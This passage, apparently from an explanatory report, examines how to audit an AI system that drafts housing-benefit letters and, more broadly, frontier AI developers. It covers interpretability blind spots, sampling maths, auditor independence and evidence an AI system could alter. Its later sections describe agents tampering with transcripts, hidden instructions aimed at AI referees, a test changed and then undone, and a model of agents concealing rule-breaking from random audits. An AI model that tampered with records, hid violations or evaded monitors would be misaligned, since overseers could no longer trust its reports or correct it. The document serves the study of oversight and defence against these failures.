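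An oracle built on the agency's model may share its mistakes, just as two officials may learn the same mistake on the same course. If the model has always treated a clause permitting a lodger as meaning that there is one, the oracle might never mention that assumption. Using an unrelated model as the oracle would not easily solve this, because the method relies on the two models having matching internals.

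An earlier version of the same model helps only if it predates the behaviour. Some behaviours arise in the first and longest stage of training, so no usable earlier version is free of them. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also report how an oracle performs when built on the model under study. They tested a worst case, in which the behaviour was fully developed in the copy. A weaker form might do less damage.

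Auditors can look for blind spots by planting a known behaviour in a copy of the model and checking whether the oracle reports it, much as the agency does with seeded errors. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), by much of the same team, found that interpretability results depended strongly on the training method used to plant the behaviour, and questioned whether such artificial models are good stand-ins for real ones.

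### Whether this only moves the reliance on experts

An oracle's answer is in plain English, but it depends on many expert decisions. People have to choose the layer, the wording of the question and the threshold for raising an alarm, and judge whether the answer reflects the model's internal activity or only paraphrases the lease. Even the specialist investigators in the British game found their probes hard to interpret and validate. A housing agency is even less able to judge such work, though it can reread a lease to check its own official. On this view, an agency that relies on internal measurements has to trust experts in neural networks instead of experts in benefit law.

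Defenders of interpretability can reply that separate teams can repeat a measurement. If the supplier preserves the model and the input, a second team can extract the activations and apply its own method, without relying on the first team's judgment. The research on blind spots shows that this can work for a general finding, since two teams reached much the same conclusion with different models. By contrast, an official can't re-examine a colleague's hunch about a lease, even though she can reread the lease itself.

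Agreement between the two teams is less reassuring if both build their oracles on the same model, because they could share a blind spot. It would be better for one team to use an oracle, another to use probes, and a third to study the drafts that the system writes from altered leases. Each team would record its conclusions before seeing the others'. The third team would need to know more about housing than about neural networks.

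Few agencies could pay for this, and they would not need it for a single letter. To investigate the refusal, a clerk could remove the consent clause from a copy of the lease, run the copy through the system several times, and check whether the drafts stop mentioning the lodger.

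## Auditing a sample, and choosing the auditor

If two officials read every draft and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 39 of the agency's 10,000 monthly letters still go out with an error that neither noticed. An auditor can estimate that number by checking a sample of letters against the leases, the payment register and the log. How much she learns depends on how many letters she reads and how she selects them, and how far her report should be trusted depends partly on who hired her.

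### How many letters to read

Suppose a share *p* of the letters is wrong and the auditor recognises a share *c* of the errors she reads. The chance that she finds no error in *n* randomly chosen letters is about (1 − *cp*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, she needs to read about 3/(*cp*) letters.

With 39 errors in 10,000 letters, *p* is 0.39%, so an auditor who recognises every error needs a sample of about 770 letters. If she recognises only 70% of errors, as the officials do, she needs about 1,100 letters, which would take about 370 hours a month at 20 minutes each. The total number of letters makes little difference, so an agency that sent 100,000 with the same error rate would need about the same sample size.

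Even if an auditor finds no errors in a sample, the full set of letters may still contain some. The table gives the largest number of wrong letters, out of 10,000, that would still be plausible (at 95% confidence) after such a result.

| Letters read, no error found | If she recognises every error | If she recognises 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 420 |
| 300 | 100 | 140 |
| 770 | 39 | 55 |
| 1,100 | 27 | 39 |

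If an audit finds no errors in 300 letters, the error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the agency would be sending 100 wrong letters a month, more than the 60 that one official working alone would miss.

Measuring the error rate takes far more work than finding one error. To estimate a rate of 0.39% to within a tenth of a percentage point, even an auditor who recognises every error would have to read about 6,000 of a month's letters. She could estimate the yearly average just as precisely by reading 1,100 letters a month and pooling the results, but a faulty prompt that ran for two weeks in May might barely change that average.

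### Choosing which letters to read

A random sample lets the auditor generalise to all the letters, but she can expect to find only about three errors in a sample of 770. If only two of the month's 39 errors could lead to an eviction, the sample has roughly a 15% chance of containing at least one of them. An auditor who cares most about evictions should therefore look first at letters that could cause one.

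Selecting by risk can also find more errors overall. Suppose 30 of the 39 errors are in the 2,000 letters that depend on a long lease. A sample of 770 from that group would contain about 12 errors instead of three. But the auditor would learn nothing about the other 8,000 letters, and she would have to know already that long leases cause errors.

She can split the sample, with 385 letters from each group, as long as she calculates an error rate for each group and weights it by the group's share of all letters. She would find about six errors, nearly all in letters with long leases. Dividing six by 770 would give an error rate of 0.8%, twice the true rate.

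The auditor can collect complaints with almost no effort, and they can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to look for. But like the court cases in Charlotin's database, they cover only errors that somebody noticed, and a tenant who receives too much has no reason to complain. An auditor should follow up complaints, but she can't use them to estimate how many letters are wrong.

The agency should not choose which letters are audited, and nobody should know the choice in advance, because officials would read those drafts more carefully. The auditor can wait until the letters are in the post, get the list of letter numbers from the mailing company, and pick from it at random.

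### When an election audit can stop

An auditor can decide how large a sample to check as the results come in. In a risk-limiting election audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the machine count has the right winner. If the evidence stays weak, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine's result.

One common method keeps a running score, starting at 1. Suppose a candidate's reported win is 60% to 40%. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Officials may stop when the score reaches 20. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the chance that the score reaches 20 and the audit confirms the wrong result is at most 5%.

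If the reported result is accurate, this takes about 150 ballots. With a reported result of 51% to 49%, it takes about 15,000, because each ballot provides much less evidence when the result is close.

The housing agency could use the same method to show that fewer than 1% of its letters are wrong. If it expects a true rate of about 0.4%, each correct letter multiplies the score by 0.996/0.99, or about 1.006, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.004/0.01, or 0.4. The auditor could stop after about 500 letters if she found no errors, and each error would add about 150 letters to the number she has to check. If 39 in 10,000 letters were wrong, she would typically stop after about 1,200. If the score never reached 20, she would check the whole month's letters.

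That last step is expensive, so an agency might be tempted to leave it out. Pennsylvania calls one of its election audits risk-limiting, but the audit does not limit the risk because its sample never expands. An audit must also be able to change the result. In Palm Beach County, Florida, a routine hand count of a sample of precincts in 2012 changed the outcome of two council contests, because the machines had credited each contest's votes to a different contest.

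The records have to last long enough, too. After India's 2019 election, officials compared paper slips with the totals on 20,675 voting machines and found discrepancies on eight. Investigators were still working on the causes in November, but the paper slips had been destroyed in September.

### When a program flags more letters than people can check

Instead of sampling, the agency could have a program examine all 10,000 letters after they go out and flag the doubtful ones. People would still have to decide which flags were right. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study this problem with a mathematical model of a regulator and a company in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*. They conclude that when there are too few people to review what an AI system flags, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection.

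To see why, suppose the agency's staff can review 300 flagged letters a month, take them in random order, and recognise every error they see.

| Setting of the program | Real errors flagged, out of 39 | Correct letters flagged | Errors staff find in 300 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags 60% of errors and 1% of correct letters | 23 | 100 | 23 |
| Medium: flags 80% and 5% | 31 | 498 | 18 |
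| Sensitive: flags 90% and 15% | 35 | 1,494 | 7 |

The most sensitive setting flags the most errors, but staff find the fewest when they use it. If the program can rank its flags by confidence, staff can avoid much of this loss by checking the highest-ranked flags first. They should also keep some time for a random sample, because even the strict setting leaves 16 errors unflagged.

The model of Jin and colleagues also lets a company respond to being caught by altering the harmful conduct slightly, so that the regulator has to detect it again. More monitoring may then give the regulator more cases without reducing the total harm, until investment in monitoring is high enough that the company stops redesigning. This result is theoretical and concerns a company that adapts deliberately. The agency's drafting system makes ordinary mistakes, so the simpler problem of too many flags is more likely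 there.

### The experiment in Gujarat

A large sample is no use if the auditor reports what her client wants to read. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing how auditors are chosen and paid makes them more honest. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

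Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the work would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

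The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which made four changes:

- Each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had drawn at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
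- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges checked a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

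The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the system did not simply attract more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visit. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

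The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it exceeded the limit tenfold. Accurate audits thus changed behaviour mainly at plants that were likely to face these penalties.

The evidence on reporting is stronger than the evidence on pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average difference in pollution, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new system. Two years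 is also too short to rule out that the colleges, too, might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

In the housing agency's case, a public audit office would similarly assign the auditor and pay her from a common fund. A second auditor would reread 220 of her 1,100 letters without seeing her verdicts. Unlike the agency's officials, the first auditor would know that someone might check any letter she passed. Her pay could depend on how often the two auditors agreed after a careful review of their differences.

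### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly choose their own outside evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat once did. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller kind of audit, in which independent experts use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against standards. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, so the proposal comes from people with an interest in their spread.

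They define four assurance levels, which tell readers how far to trust a conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months; use of several versions of a model, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in parts not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
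| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was the best anyone was achieving. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

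At the first two levels, the auditor has to assume that the company is not actively deceiving her. If the pollution auditors in Gujarat had worked at level 2, they could have caught a plant with sloppy records, but not one that had built a second, hidden outlet.

A correct finding can also mislead when readers apply it too widely. An auditor might show that a developer's best-known public product is well controlled, while the company internally uses a riskier model that she never saw. The product may change soon after the audit, for instance if the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and want each conclusion to lapse when the conditions behind it change. At the housing agency, an audit of letters written with version 8 of the prompt should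 not count as evidence about version 9.

There are also few people to do this work. The paper estimates that specialised organisations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. By contrast, Gujarat's regulator could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment just for medium-sized polluters in two regions. Assigning auditors to AI developers at random would be harder, because there might be only a handful of qualified organisations to choose from, and several might have worked for the same developer before.

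### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Evaluators of frontier AI get most of their money from philanthropy and developers. An auditor whose contract makes the fee independent of the result may still want another contract or continued access to the company's models. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy as other possible sources of funding. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

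AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the donors of these credits, and AVERI might one day audit all three. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that companies may pay for audits but not select the auditor. Such a rule would remove the risk that a company drops an auditor over an unwelcome report. But the Gujarat experiment does not show that this rule would be enough, because it combined random assignment with a fixed fee, repeat readings and later a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues argue that these parts support each other, because an assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still take a side payment.

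Developers can also influence an audit's result through its scope. Most evaluations are done under confidential contracts, in which the company negotiates what the evaluator examines, when, and what she may publish. For example, when the evaluation organisation METR investigated an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to be able to widen the scope if they find something. A company that refuses access without good reason should then expect the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion.

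One proposed compromise is to give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, and to publish a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The auditor would state publicly that the summary is fair, because a company that writes its own summary could otherwise leave out the worst finding.

Giving an auditor access to a model is partly a technical problem. A developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and an evaluator doesn't want to reveal the test questions, since the developer could train the model to pass. In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tried a solution by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, inside a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI.

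MINT Research describes several limits of this trial. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the report confirming that the enclave was genuine. The model also fitted on a single chip, which the largest models do not. The computing overhead was less than 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The trial made progress on access, but AVERI's report to Google was confidential and no score was made public.

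Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that even full access to a finished model may come too late, because a model could start scheming midway through training and learn to hide it before release. Apollo wants outside evaluators to examine intermediate versions of the model, its training data and the developer's response to warning signs, and hopes to carry out these assessments itself.

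### Laws and pledges in late 2026

Illinois has gone furthest toward compulsory audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish a summary. Developers will still commission their own auditors, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, but outsiders will be able to question the published summaries.

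The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. California has taken up the idea of a public register of AI auditors. A register can help buyers avoid unqualified auditors, but it does not by itself change who selects or pays the auditor.

At the federal level, the main step so far is a one-page voluntary agreement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it sets out four layers:

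- controls that track how models behave during training and use
- an internal team that verifies these controls and fixes problems
- an outside auditor who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audit reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says a new government task force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be early February 2027.

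The companies have since accepted some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that they would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by the same day. Each company will hire its own auditor, who may start work a month before the standards she is supposed to apply are in place.

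The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company for years could see much more than one who tests a model for three weeks. But she would also get to know the staff and depend on the company for access, so it matters even more that someone other than the company pays her and that she is free to publish.

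### Whether audits become rituals

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* that audits can become rituals that comfort people without giving them much information. In his account, auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and the organisation responds by producing the paperwork they look for. Because nobody has a clear measure of whether an audit works, a scandal tends to lead to demands for more audits, and few people ask whether the existing ones were useful.

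Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that rigid standards could reduce AI audits to ticking boxes, while loose ones would let companies shop for a favourable opinion.

Gujarat's old system fits Power's description closely. Plants bought reports, and auditors filled them with figures just under the limit. The regulator did not believe the reports, so it gave them little more than a formal review. Rules on qualifications and rotation did not prevent this. Laux expected rotation to improve auditors' incentives, and perhaps it did a little, but a firm that had to leave a plant after three years still needed a reputation for leniency to be hired by the next one.

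The experiment also shows that a ritual audit can become a real check within two years. The same audit firms, with much the same staff and forms, reported far more truthfully once plants could no longer choose them and someone repeated their measurements. This counts against the view that audits inevitably decay, though it supports Power's point about measuring whether they work. The repeat measurements let the researchers do this, and without them the old reports would have looked like proof that the plants were clean.

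AI developers may be harder to audit. Smoke has a legal limit and an instrument that measures it, so two people can take the same reading ten days apart. Many errors in benefit letters can be checked in a similar way, but no instrument measures a company's safety culture. The White House accord also resembles the arrangement Power criticised, since three of its four layers consist of people checking controls or reading reports about them.

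An audit under the accord could still be more than a ritual, depending on how the auditor tests the controls. She could read the developer's procedures and confirm that a monitoring team exists. Or, with the company's permission, she could add known cases of misbehaviour to a model's real transcripts and measure what share of them the monitoring team catches, as long as the model cannot hide or alter the evidence. A second auditor could then repeat the test with different cases.

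## When the AI system can alter the evidence

Officials at a housing agency may want the AI system that drafts their letters to save notes in tenants' files too, so that they don't have to type them. With that permission, the system can wrongly demand 640 euros from a tenant who owes nothing and also write "duplicate payment in March" in her file. A colleague who checks the letter against the file will find that the two agree. The fault that produced the wrong letter can just as easily produce a matching note, so this can happen without any deception.

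### How evidence fails

| What goes wrong | At the agency | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The log omits an event | The system opens a tax file and its log has no entry for this | The tax office's own list of who opened the file |
| An entry disappears | The first draft is gone from the log | A hash chain whose latest code an outsider holds, plus a second copy to restore the text |
| An entry changes | "One payment" becomes "two payments" | The same hash chain and second copy |
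| The log gains a false entry | A note claims that the landlord confirmed a lodger | A call to the landlord |
| AI text enters a reference record | The system's summary of a lease ends up in the file as a fact about the tenant | Labels on AI-written entries, and checks that go back to the original lease |
| The record contains text meant to sway its reader | A remark in the file urges reviewers to approve the letter | A reviewer who sees only the source documents |

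*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that at least 20% of the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

A hash chain does not reveal omissions or false entries, so the agency can find them only by comparing the log with someone else's record of the same event.

Omissions are more likely when several agents share the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government paper, points out that the planning behind a decision may be spread across many agents and handoffs, so no single log contains all of it. If one agent reads the lease, another calculates the benefit and a third writes the letter, a reviewer may be unable to find out where the reference to the lodger came from, even if each log lists everything its agent did.

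Text meant to sway a reader is a particular problem for AI reviewers, because they receive their instructions and the documents they review in the same form. Joshua Gans, in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, analyses this problem in academic peer review, where authors can hide instructions to an AI referee in their papers. He finds that when the AI's reviews are poor and journals detect a moderate share of the manipulation, only authors with weak papers attempt it, so catching them reveals which papers are weak. The agency could apply the same reasoning. If its software finds such text in a file, the software should send the case to an official, because quietly removing the text would also remove a reason for suspicion.

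Replacing the reviewing model with a more capable one may not be enough. Strange Loop Canon concludes from its experiment with AI auditors that independence depends on the system around a model, including what the model sees and when it may change its decision.

### AI text in reference records

A reference record can become unreliable without anyone tampering with it. Suppose the wrong letter about March goes out. In July, the drafting system summarises the tenant's file, including the "duplicate payment", and a clerk saves the summary. In October, a second model checks a new letter about the same tenant and finds two documents that mention the duplicate payment. They look like separate evidence, but both come from the original error.

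Every log entry in this example is accurate, since the system did write the letter and the clerk did save the summary. But the false statement has moved from an output into a record that people use to check outputs. If two officials miss 39 wrong letters a month, and each letter leaves one false statement in a different tenant's file, 468 files will contain one after a year. Published court rulings that mention invented cases can mislead lawyers who search them later in the same way.

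The same thing could happen in a hospital if an AI system that writes up consultations wrongly records a penicillin allergy. The next doctor may check a prescription against that note, and a later summary may repeat it. A pharmacist would then find the allergy in two places, although both entries come from the same error.

An experiment suggests that AI systems rarely notice falsified research data. Qubit's *Magyar kutató figyelmeztet* (2026) describes how Bálint Gyevnár, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah altered datasets, added misleading descriptions and let AI agents running on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look for data to analyse. The agents downloaded the altered data in 84% of 450 runs, reached false or misleading conclusions in 50% and noticed the alteration in only 6%.

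The experiment shows how readily agents treated a file as a source of facts. Because the researchers altered this data deliberately, the experiment does not show how often AI text enters records by accident or how much harm it does there. The best defence they found was to instruct the agent to audit where the data came from, but this relies on signs of trustworthiness that a fraudster might be able to fake.

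The agency can check origins more reliably in its own files. It can store AI-written summaries apart from leases, bank statements and officials' notes, and bar the checking program from using the summaries as evidence. The label identifying a summary as AI-written has to stay with any text copied from it. Otherwise, if a clerk pastes a sentence from a summary into her own note, the system's claim will appear to be hers.

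### Why more reviewers do not help

Suppose the records for 20 of the month's 200 errors have changed to match the wrong letters. The official and her colleague each miss 30% of the other 180 errors, with an error correlation of 0.5, so both miss 19.5% of them, or about 35. With the 20 hidden errors, about 55 wrong letters go out, compared with 39 when the records are sound.

| Reviewers | Visible errors missed, out of 180 | Hidden errors missed, out of 20 | Wrong letters sent |
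|---|---|---|---|
| One who catches 70% | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Two, with an error correlation of 0.5 | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Two, with unrelated misses | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Any number of perfect reviewers | 0 | 20 | 20 |

More staff, better training and greater independence help reviewers catch more of the visible errors but none of the hidden ones, because even a careful reader of those 20 files would have good reason to approve the letters.

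The agency's usual measurements would not reveal the problem either. Two officials who miss errors independently would each find 126 errors, about 88 of them the same. The capture-recapture estimate would then be 180 errors in total, so the officials would think 16 remained when 36 did.

Testing reviewers with seeded errors would also give a reassuring result if the agency paired each wrong letter with an accurate file. The agency could instead alter the file in some test cases. If good reviewers caught almost none of these errors, the agency would know it had to change what they read.

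*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If one AI system can reproduce another's behaviour exactly, nobody can distinguish them by examining their behaviour alone. The same is true of an imperfect imitation that matches in every respect the evaluator can observe. A second evaluator who observes the same things therefore adds nothing, but one who can observe something else might notice a difference.

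A reviewer of the letters should therefore check them against a source the drafting system cannot change. A program that compares all 10,000 letters with the payment register would find any hidden errors about amounts with almost no effort. If the errors were about leases, an auditor would have to obtain the original leases. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20 hidden errors, she would need a random sample of about 1,400 letters, which would take roughly 470 hours to check at 20 minutes each.

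### Software independence

Voting researchers faced the same problem with machines that stored votes only electronically. If the software gave one vote in fifty to the wrong candidate, every recount of the electronic file would produce the same wrong total.

To avoid this, the cryptographer Ron Rivest and John Wack of the American standards body NIST proposed a criterion they called software independence. A voting system meets it if an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable error in the election result. The software may still contain faults, but people must have some way to discover a wrong result without relying on the software.

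If voters mark paper ballots by hand or check the printed choices, a hand count can expose a wrong machine total, because the machine cannot rewrite the paper afterwards. Rivest and Wack also defined a stronger standard, which requires that officials can correct the result without holding another election. Paper ballots can meet this standard because a full hand count gives the right winner.

The same reasoning shows why the agency needs a record that its drafting system cannot edit. Suppose the system can change every record a reviewer consults. Then for any wrong letter, some set of entries would make it look right. If the system writes those entries, through a fault or for any other reason, the reviewer sees exactly what she would see if the letter were correct, and no procedure based on those records can detect the error. To detect it, she needs at least one record that the system cannot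 change and that would be different if the letter were correct.

A log that the drafting system writes itself does not meet this requirement, even with a perfect hash chain. The register's March entry meets it for amounts. To check on the supposed lodger, the agency needs the original lease and perhaps a statement from the landlord. A judgment about hardship may have no outside record, but an official can write down her own view before she sees the draft and store it where the system cannot change it.

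An outside record is necessary but not sufficient. Software independence makes a wrong result detectable, but someone still has to check for errors. The outside record also has to be accurate, which is why the bank's list remains useful as a check on the register.

The agency can lose this protection without noticing. If it later lets the drafting system issue refunds, the system will gain permission to write to the payment register. The comparison program will still run, but it will no longer compare the letters with an outside record. The agency should therefore review its outside records whenever it gives the system a new tool.

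*Truthgate* (2026) compared an AI judge that read coding agents' transcripts with a program that checked a signed record the agents could not edit. In a pilot of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two caught different things. The record was useful for events that never appeared in a transcript, such as a network access attempt counted by the operating system. It also preserved a change that an agent had made to a test and then undone.

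The pilot doesn't show how well the record would withstand an attack, because the agent never noticed that it could tamper with its transcript. Only scripted agents tampered with transcripts, in a separate demonstration. The program that checked the record failed its preregistered criterion, and would have passed only with corrections for two faults the researchers found later. The researchers recommend giving the signed record to the judge instead of replacing the judge with fixed rules. That seems sensible for the agency too, since someone who understands what a manual override means still has to interpret the register entry.

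### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office scandal shows the harm people can suffer when institutions trust a computer record that nobody can check independently. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, ordinary accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, had contracts under which the Post Office made them repay shortfalls. When Horizon showed money missing, many paid from their savings. British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

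Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

The law made the records harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it did not. A subpostmaster who said the shortfall was not real therefore had to point to a fault, but most of the evidence of faults was in records that Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

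In December 2019, the High Court found that errors in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in those accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Horizon therefore failed the test that Rivest and Wack had proposed for voting machines. Branches had cash and receipts, but often had no complete second record of their transactions to show that Horizon's was wrong.

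In this case, people wrote the software, other people could change its data, and managers and lawyers defended the results for years. No AI system altered evidence, but the presumption of reliability would be at least as dangerous for an AI system that can edit its own records, because even its operator might not know that an entry had changed.

People who challenge AI decisions already face similar obstacles. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) finds that courts often dismiss such cases, or the parties settle them, because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. The housing agency should have to produce a payment record that the drafting system could not have written, or withdraw its demand for 640 euros, without the tenant having to prove that the system has a fault.

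### Gans and Holden's model of audits and concealment

If an AI system responds to penalties, the agency might hope to deter violations with occasional audits. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examine this approach in an October 2026 NBER working paper, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* explains that a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect it. The agent can do the task as authorised, or break the rules and put effort into hiding the violation.

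A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why surviving evidence matters. Let *g* be what the agent gains by breaking a rule, *a* the chance of an audit, *s* the chance that evidence survives for the auditor to find, and *F* the penalty. Ignoring the cost of hiding, breaking the rule pays if

*g* > *a* × *s* × *F*

Suppose the gain from breaking a rule is 1, the penalty is 50 and the provider audits 5% of runs. If evidence always survives, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than the gain. If evidence survives only 30% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.75, and breaking the rule becomes worthwhile.

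The provider could respond with more audits. That deters some violations, but it also increases the benefit of hiding the rest. Reducing the chance that evidence survives from 100% to 30% lowers the agent's expected penalty by 1.75 at a 5% audit rate and by 3.5 at 10%. Suppose hiding evidence lowers the agent's payoff by 2, and compare three agents with different gains. Each figure is the agent's gain minus its expected penalty, and minus a further 2 if it hides evidence. Complying is worth 0.

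| Gain from breaking the rule | With 5% audits | With 10% audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Openly −1.5, hidden −1.75: complies | Openly −4, hidden −2.5: complies |
| 3 | Openly 0.5, hidden 0.25: breaks the rule openly | Openly −2, hidden −0.5: complies |
| 4 | Openly 1.5, hidden 1.25: breaks the rule openly | Openly −1, hidden 0.5: breaks the rule and hides it |

Doubling the audits makes one agent comply and leads the other to hide its violations. If each agent has 1,000 opportunities, the number of violations falls from 2,000 to 1,000. The number discovered falls further, from 100 to 30, because audits now find evidence of only three in ten of the violations they examine. A manager who counted discoveries would think misconduct had fallen by 70%, when it had fallen by half. Market Business News reports the paper's warning that fewer detections among the remaining violators may not mean the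 problem has gone away.

In this example, audits can still deter the last agent if the provider inspects more than about 13% of its runs. If the agent could not alter the record, 8% would be enough. But if hiding destroyed all the evidence for the same cost of 2, the agent would keep a net gain of 2 however often the provider audited and however large the penalty, because audits would never find anything to penalize.

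Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions. Evidence must survive attempts to hide it, the provider must be able to set a strong enough penalty, and the agent must not learn before acting whether its run will be audited. *Blindfold* (2026), which covers ways to keep the choice of runs to audit secret, cites their paper for the last condition. At the agency, an auditor meets that condition by picking letters after they are sent, as long as nobody can change the records between then and the audit.

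Their model also suggests reducing what an agent gains by breaking rules. If a task is impossible and the agent gets credit only for finishing it, stopping earns nothing but cheating might. If the worst penalty for cheating is losing that credit, the agent has nothing to lose by trying. A provider can change this by also giving credit for recognising that the task cannot be done safely. For the drafting system, sending a case to an official because a page of the lease is missing should count as a success. This could help even if the system never hides anything, since it removes a reason to guess.

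### Whether trained models respond this way

Gans and Holden assume that an agent weighs gains against expected penalties. A company can build penalties into an AI system's training, but the system pays no fine when an auditor at the housing agency later finds a violation. The prospect of an audit can affect its behaviour there only through what it learned in training or reads in its instructions. Gans and Holden's result is theoretical, and they did not test it on working systems.

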